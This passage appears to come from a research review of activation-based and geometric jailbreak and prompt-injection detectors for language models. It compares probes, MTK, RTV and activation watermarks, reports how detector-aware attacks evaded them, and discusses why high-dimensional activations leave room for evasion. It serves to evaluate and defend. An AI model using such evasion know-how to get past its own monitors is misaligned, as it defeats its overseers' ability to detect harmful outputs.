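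The first four rows use the default threshold. The last row uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

The drop in false alarms came from the change in data. When Kale and Vishwanath kept the standard data and changed only how they fitted the probe, it still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications. However, the new fitting method explains most of the rise from 79% to 95% in the last row, since the probe reached 91% with that method on the standard data. In new applications, the matched probe missed many attacks that had no formatting.

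The same data also improved a text-only filter, which distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. But the filter's threshold transferred poorly to new applications, where it caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 82% for the probe. This is a practical reason to read activations even when the text contains most of the information.

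### Could the same shortcuts explain the geometric results?

Any answer is an inference, because the geometric studies mostly didn't run these controls. Length seems the most likely explanation for the barcodes of poisoned batches, since batches that large magnify any small difference. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that poisoned examples in their training data can have more tokens because of how they were built, and Fay and colleagues drew their batches from the same project. The dimension profiles of Viswanathan and colleagues are less likely to reflect length, because that study compared prompts of similar length.

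Phrasing is a bigger concern for methods based on neighbours or distances. Wang and colleagues projected activations onto their two main axes and found harmful prompts next to their sanitised copies, while prompts from other collections formed separate groups. If the full space has the same arrangement, the nearest neighbours of a question about making bread would be questions about making bombs, and a neighbour-based detector would make the same mistake as the probes. Zhang and colleagues used Alpaca, Dolly and AdvBench as sources for MTK's reference banks, and the probe study includes all three.

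Some evidence suggests that MTK does better than this. Its AUROC was as high as 0.929 when Zhang and colleagues took the malicious half of the bank from HarmfulQA, a collection of harmful questions, so its success doesn't depend on one collection's wording. Its 2% false positive rate on OR-Bench isn't comparable with the 29% to 42% for Tsatsos's probes, because MTK's bank included OR-Bench prompts and it was tested on an easier selection of them.

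Position in a conversation can't explain the geometric results on language models, because those studies used single prompts instead of long agent runs. Image detectors are the best protected against such confounds, because an attacked image differs from its clean original only by the perturbation, which makes the original a matched control. A detector could still respond only to the size of the perturbation, and Ma and colleagues controlled for this with random noise.

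Researchers could settle much of this for language models by running MTK, a Mahalanobis detector or a batch barcode on Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins and look-alikes and counting the false alarms.

### Geometry and probes on the same inputs

Few studies test a geometric feature and a simple linear method on the same inputs. These four come closest:

| Study | Geometric method | Simpler method | Result |
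|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Learned distance between activations before and after reading | Logistic regression on their difference | AUROC 0.983–0.994 against 0.994–0.999 |
| Fay and colleagues | Barcodes of 4,096 prompts | Linear classifiers on single prompts | Perfect against nearly perfect, from far more data per decision |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Probe on dimension profile | Probe on entropy profile | Entropy ahead in most comparisons |
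| Zhang and colleagues | Neighbour ranks (MTK) | Alignment with a refusal vector | Average AUROC 0.94 against 0.76 |

Only the comparison by Abdelnabi and colleagues uses the same labelled examples for both methods and classifies each input. For the learned distance, they trained a neural network to place the "before" activation close to the "after" activation for clean text and far from it for poisoned text. With the best layers for each method, the ordinary linear probe had a higher AUROC on all five models for which they report both, by 0.005 to 0.016. The learned distance also varied more with the choice of layers on Llama 3 70B, where its AUROC ranged from 0.833 to 0.987, while the probe stayed above 0.93 at every tested layer except the first.

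MTK is the only geometric method that clearly beats its baseline, but that baseline was a fixed direction rather than a probe trained on the 1,600 labelled prompts in MTK's bank. Fitting a logistic regression to those prompts at each layer would take minutes and show whether the neighbour ranks improve on a linear probe. None of the four studies compares Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimension or a single-prompt barcode with such a probe.

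There is little evidence that a geometric feature beats a well-trained probe at detecting fixed attacks on language models. The best remaining argument for geometry is that a one-sided distance requires no examples of attacks. TaskTracker weakens that argument, because its probe was trained without jailbreaks or malicious requests and still detected them. But training the probe required labelled examples of inserted instructions, and a defender who can't guess what form an attack will take may not be able to create the right examples.

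## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

Almost every detection rate so far comes from tests against a fixed attack. An attacker who knows the detector can instead search for an input that achieves the attack's aim and that the detector still scores as harmless. One early geometric detector failed badly against such attackers. Two recent ones did much better, but their designers ran the tests, which were probably small.

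### The 2018 precedent

Ma and colleagues' detector, which estimates local intrinsic dimension, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.998 against five fixed attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested it on CIFAR-10 that same year, against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the defence. Accuracy fell to 5%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels.

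The study covered nine defences from one conference. Its attacks completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh, although the designers had argued that their defences would withstand attackers with full access.

The seven failures had a common cause, obfuscated gradients. Attackers usually search for adversarial inputs by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input helps the attack most. A defence obfuscates the gradient if it makes that direction missing, random or useless. The search then stalls and the defence looks strong, but the adversarial inputs still exist and a better search will find them.

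Detector-aware tests have since become more common for image detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify, their method for moving a trained detector to a new classifier, only against attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. The tests covered three image collections, three pairs of networks and four attacks. Overall, GraphRectify had a higher AUROC than a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier, but it had no clear advantage when training data were scarcest. The results support reusing a detector, but without a linear probe for comparison, they don't show that its geometry makes it hard to evade.

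### Five jailbreak detectors

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent tests on language models. They compared Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which ranks a prompt's neighbours at every layer, with four detectors that use activations or gradients. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and adapted the GCG attack to each detector. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

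| Detector | Fixed GCG caught, Llama 2 | Detector-aware caught, Llama 2 | Detector-aware caught, Vicuna | Succeeded and escaped, Llama 2 | Succeeded and escaped, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

When attackers adapted to the detectors, the other four detectors became nearly useless. MTK also got worse, with its miss rate on Llama 2 rising from 5% to 24%, but it still caught most attacks.

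The comparison leaves out SelfDefend, the best of the rivals on fixed attacks, as well as SmoothLLM and GradCuff, which Zhang and colleagues' own overview lists as resistant to adaptive attacks. It also lacks a plain linear probe. The closest substitute is HSF, a small neural classifier that caught only 38% of the fixed attacks.

### How precise are the MTK figures?

The last two columns of the table are products. On Llama 2, 72% of the attacks on MTK got the model to comply and MTK missed 24%, so Zhang and colleagues report 0.72 × 0.24 = 17%. The product is exact if they measured the 24% on successful attacks only, but they don't say whether they did. If they measured it on all attempts, the product is correct only if success and evading detection are independent.

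If jailbreak success and evasion are not independent, the share of prompts that both jailbroke the model and evaded detection could be anywhere from 0%, if every missed prompt was a failed jailbreak, to 24%, if every missed prompt succeeded. On Vicuna, where 88% of prompts succeeded and 15% were missed, the range is 3% to 15%. The upper ends seem more likely, because a failed jailbreak probably still resembles a harmful request, which MTK also tends to flag.

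MTK still leads despite this uncertainty. Even at 24%, its figure on Llama 2 would be below the lowest possible figure for any of the other four, which is 39% for HSF.

The number of prompts is a bigger problem. The paper describes 500 attack prompts per test, but its detailed results for MTK on Llama 2 suggest far fewer. Of the 27 detection rates in those results, 24 are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, such as 76% (16/21) and 95% (20/21). That would be a strange coincidence with 500 prompts. If each test used only about 21, a measured rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 89%.

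Those 27 results cover three versions of the attack on MTK. Detection averaged 85%, and the attack success rate multiplied by the rate of escaping detection never exceeded 19%. The average detection rate drops to 81% without the six cases in which no attack succeeded and MTK flagged everything. In the worst case for detection, MTK caught only 29% of attacks, although just 21% of all attacks in that case got the model to comply.

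### Robust, or only hard to test?

MTK's score has no usable gradient because a neighbour's rank stays the same while an activation moves, then jumps when two neighbours change places. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study therefore had to use smooth substitutes for the score. Zhang and colleagues argue that these substitutes failed because MTK captures real regularities in how harmless prompts behave. The 2018 study gives a reason to doubt this explanation, since it counted local intrinsic dimension, another nearest-neighbour measure, among the defences with obfuscated gradients.

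*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several warning signs that a defence has blocked the search without removing the adversarial inputs:

- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks that use no gradients do better than attacks that use them.
- Attacks fail even with no limit on how much they may change the input.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient search found none.
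- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

Most of these checks apply to images, but MTK's results allow a similar one. An attacker who puts more weight on escaping detection should escape more often. In one version of the attack, detection did eventually fall, from 80% to 29%. In another, it rose from 75% to 100%. In the third, it moved between 71% and 95% with no clear trend.

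This pattern suggests that the substitutes were a poor guide to MTK's actual score. It could also mean that the harmful request, which stays in the prompt throughout, is hard to hide. A test with attacks that don't need gradients would help separate the two explanations. Until someone runs one, MTK's 76% and 85% are best read as results against these attacks only.

### A detector with usable gradients

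Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) avoids this problem because its score is a smooth function of 15 angles to the refusal direction. Derya and Sunar gave their attacker the definition of the score, the data used to calibrate it and the threshold.

In JBShield's original evaluation, an attack adapted to the detector had a reported success rate of 0%. Before building RTV, Derya and Sunar adapted the attack differently and succeeded against the detector with up to 53% of their prompts. Against the full system, which also steers flagged prompts towards safe behaviour, their success rate reached 31%. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't fix the weakness.

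Two detector-aware attacks on RTV, each tested on 100 prompts, succeeded 4% and 7% of the time. At that sample size, the 7% is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The stronger attack also needed 13 times as many search steps per prompt as the attack on JBShield, and about 7,350 steps per successful jailbreak compared with 74.

The tests used only one model, Llama 3 8B, and compared RTV only with JBShield, so they don't show how a linear probe would have done. The evasion term in the printed attack formula also seems to have the wrong sign, which would have pushed prompts away from the harmless cluster. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack undermined its own attempt at evasion and the 7% means very little.

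The third reason is that both attacks are derived from GCG, which RTV handles fairly well. RTV missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, even though PAIR isn't designed to evade the detector. The PAIR results don't include how many of the missed prompts got a harmful answer, so the 42% isn't directly comparable with the 7%. Still, an attacker who knows the detector also knows which existing attacks it handles badly, and a worst-case figure should account for that.

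### A secret direction

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model so that its activations line up with a randomly chosen direction whenever its response is harmful. The detector measures the angle between the activations and that direction. The direction is meant to stay secret, because an attacker needs it to evade the detector. The attacker knows everything else about the method but can't query the detector.

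High dimensionality helps the defender. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so an attacker who evades a detector that uses one direction learns almost nothing about another.

The study includes a supervised activation probe, trained on the same data and layers as the watermark. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column covers attacks prepared against a stand-in for the real monitor.

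| Monitor | What it reads | Missed, fixed AutoDAN | Missed, detector-aware AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The probe did worst against the detector-aware attack, even though the attacker had only a separately trained copy of it. Aremu and colleagues explain that any retrained probe learns much the same direction. This is a serious weakness, since anyone with the model and some labelled prompts can train such a copy.

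The watermark's 37% miss rate understates the risk, because the rate was 68% when the attacker ignored the monitor, and a sensible attacker would choose whichever attack works better. Taking the worse result for each monitor, the watermark missed 68% and the others missed 88% to 93%. The watermark still has the best result in the table, but its lead over the probe shrinks from 56 percentage points to 25.

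Aremu and colleagues also tested attackers who have the detector's key. Every attack prepared against a given key escaped the detector with that key, by construction, while 24% to 59% escaped detectors with other keys. The protection would therefore disappear if the key leaked. The study didn't include attackers who can query the detector. The fine-tuning changed scores on seven standard benchmarks only slightly, by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points.

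These results do not show whether geometric detectors resist informed attackers better than probes do, because the probe was tested with a different attack, a different model and a stricter threshold than MTK and RTV were.

### Attacks aimed at other defences

Fay and colleagues describe their barcode signature as robust even to adaptive attacks. Their evidence comes from LLMail-Inject, a collection of prompt injections from a public competition run by Microsoft. Competitors tried to get past four defences, used separately and together, including TaskTracker, a detector that compares activations before and after the model reads a text.

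No competitor was trying to change a barcode. An injection that escapes TaskTracker has to alter the activations in the directions its classifier measures, but it could leave the distances between prompts much the same. The check therefore tests whether the signature survives attacks designed for other defences. It doesn't show what would happen if someone attacked the barcode itself.

The comparison is also very small. It uses one cloud of clean activations and one cloud of attacks, from a single layer of Mistral 7B.

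| Statistic | Clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 64 | 50 |
| Median death of 0-bars | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mean death of 0-bars | 55.4 | 51.7 |
| Number of loops | 12 | 4 |
| Median birth of loops | 69.4 | 84.9 |

The mean death of the 0-bars was the most informative feature in the main experiments, where a higher mean indicated an attack. Here the attack cloud has the lower mean. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack prompts that lie very close together, and prefer the median, which is higher for the attack cloud. Neither difference is convincing. If we treat the bars as independent, the standard error of the difference in means is about 4.8, larger than the difference.

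The attack cloud has fewer points, which may partly explain why the drop in loops looks more impressive. If loops appeared independently and in proportion to the number of points, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 4 would occur about one time in ten.

The two clouds also differ in who wrote the text. The competition data had no clean counterparts, so Fay and colleagues had a language model write 100 clean emails, which they checked by hand. Only 64 appear in the results, and they don't explain why. A difference between the machine-written emails and the competitors' attacks could come from writing style as easily as from malicious content.

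The stability theorem bounds the change in the barcode by how far the activations move, so it guarantees little when an attacker can move them a long way. An attacker could also evade a batch detector by sending only a few attacks, because a handful among 4,096 prompts will hardly change the barcode.

### Does harm have to show in the geometry?

The case for geometric robustness is that an attacker's two aims may conflict. Derya and Sunar argue that breaking a refusal means pushing activations away from the refusal direction, whereas looking harmless to RTV requires the opposite. In their tests, the attacker could suppress refusal for 95% of prompts but could rarely also match the harmless pattern. The few successful attacks took 181 search steps on average, compared with 515 across all prompts. Derya and Sunar conclude that the conflict is weak for some requests and that more searching doesn't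 remove it for the rest.

Their measurements count against part of this argument. At layer 18, the attacks on JBShield lay between the harmful and the harmless prompts. Breaking the refusal had thus moved prompts towards the harmless side, and the two aims seem to align at that layer. The conflict is more plausible in deeper layers, where the same prompts moved back towards the harmful group. Each layer transforms the activations again, and an attacker who controls one layer has limited control over the next.

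Derya and Sunar also point out that every prompt that escaped RTV broke the refusal too. This adds little, because refusal was suppressed in 95% of cases, so there is a better than even chance that all 11 escapes would fall among them by luck.

A broader version of the argument is that a model has to represent a harmful request in order to answer it. Aremu and colleagues' results on fixed attacks fit this. Across four families of jailbreak, the two activation monitors had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.97, while Llama Guard, which classifies text, fell as low as 0.41. Disguising the words had not removed the signal from the activations, though these attackers weren't trying to remove it.

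The opposing argument is that a space with thousands of dimensions gives an attacker plenty of room to evade a detector. Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why SaP, which draws flat boundaries around the region of safe activations, fails. An attacker can keep the activations inside every boundary and still move them in many directions.

The same reasoning applies to MTK. The 1,600 activations it stores differ along at most 1,599 independent directions at each layer. If a new activation moves at a right angle to all of these directions, its squared distance to every stored activation changes by the same amount, so the ranks stay the same. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has at least 2,497 such independent directions. RTV is insensitive to even more directions because it uses only one number at each layer and token it checks.

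Measuring more directions doesn't fully solve the problem. Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can evade activation-based detectors, including those that use Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and Derya and Sunar acknowledge this.

An attacker chooses words and can't set activations directly, so the directions the detector ignores may be impossible to reach with text, or may not be able to carry a harmful request. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives the attacker about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ both broke the refusal and passed the detector, 10⁶⁰ would still work. Unless harmful requests are tightly linked to activation geometry, a detector's resistance depends mostly on how much computation it takes to find such a string.

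For some requests, activations can't be tightly linked to the user's intent. A thief and a shopkeeper can ask about common shoplifting methods in exactly the same words, and the activations will be identical.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that any defence that checks whether an activation lies close to a harmless region at a single layer will miss an input made to lie inside that region. The paper also reported experiments with a probe that reads the model's response, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave those results unsupported. The theoretical claim doesn't depend on the experiments and is close to true by definition. It leaves open whether an attacker could make a harmful input lie inside the region at every layer at once. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might do this against MTK.

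### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved that a robust detector of perturbed images can always be turned into a robust classifier.

Suppose a classifier with a detector attached is robust on some image to changes of size up to ε. This means that it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and that for any image within ε it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. From it, we can build a classifier that never raises an alarm. Given a possibly attacked image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 for an image the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

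If the attacker changed the image by at most ε/2, the search succeeds, because the clean original is within range. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be right. The new classifier is therefore robust to changes half as large as those the detector can handle.

The theorem gives a quick check on bold claims. Suppose a detector and classifier together fail on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images, counting false alarms as failures, when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with 90% accuracy under changes of up to 8 levels. In the 2018 tests, the best defence on CIFAR-10 at that limit kept 47% accuracy. A weak test would therefore be a likelier explanation for the detector's result than a huge advance in robust classification.

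The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. The classifier in its proof would have to search an enormous number of images, so it could exist in principle but be too slow to use. A detector might also be robust because finding the inputs that fool it takes too much computation, a possibility the theorem doesn't cover.

The proof is also hard to apply to jailbreaks because it assumes that every input within a certain distance of the original should get the same label. That is reasonable for small changes to pixels, but changing one word can turn a request for a cake recipe into a request for a bomb recipe.
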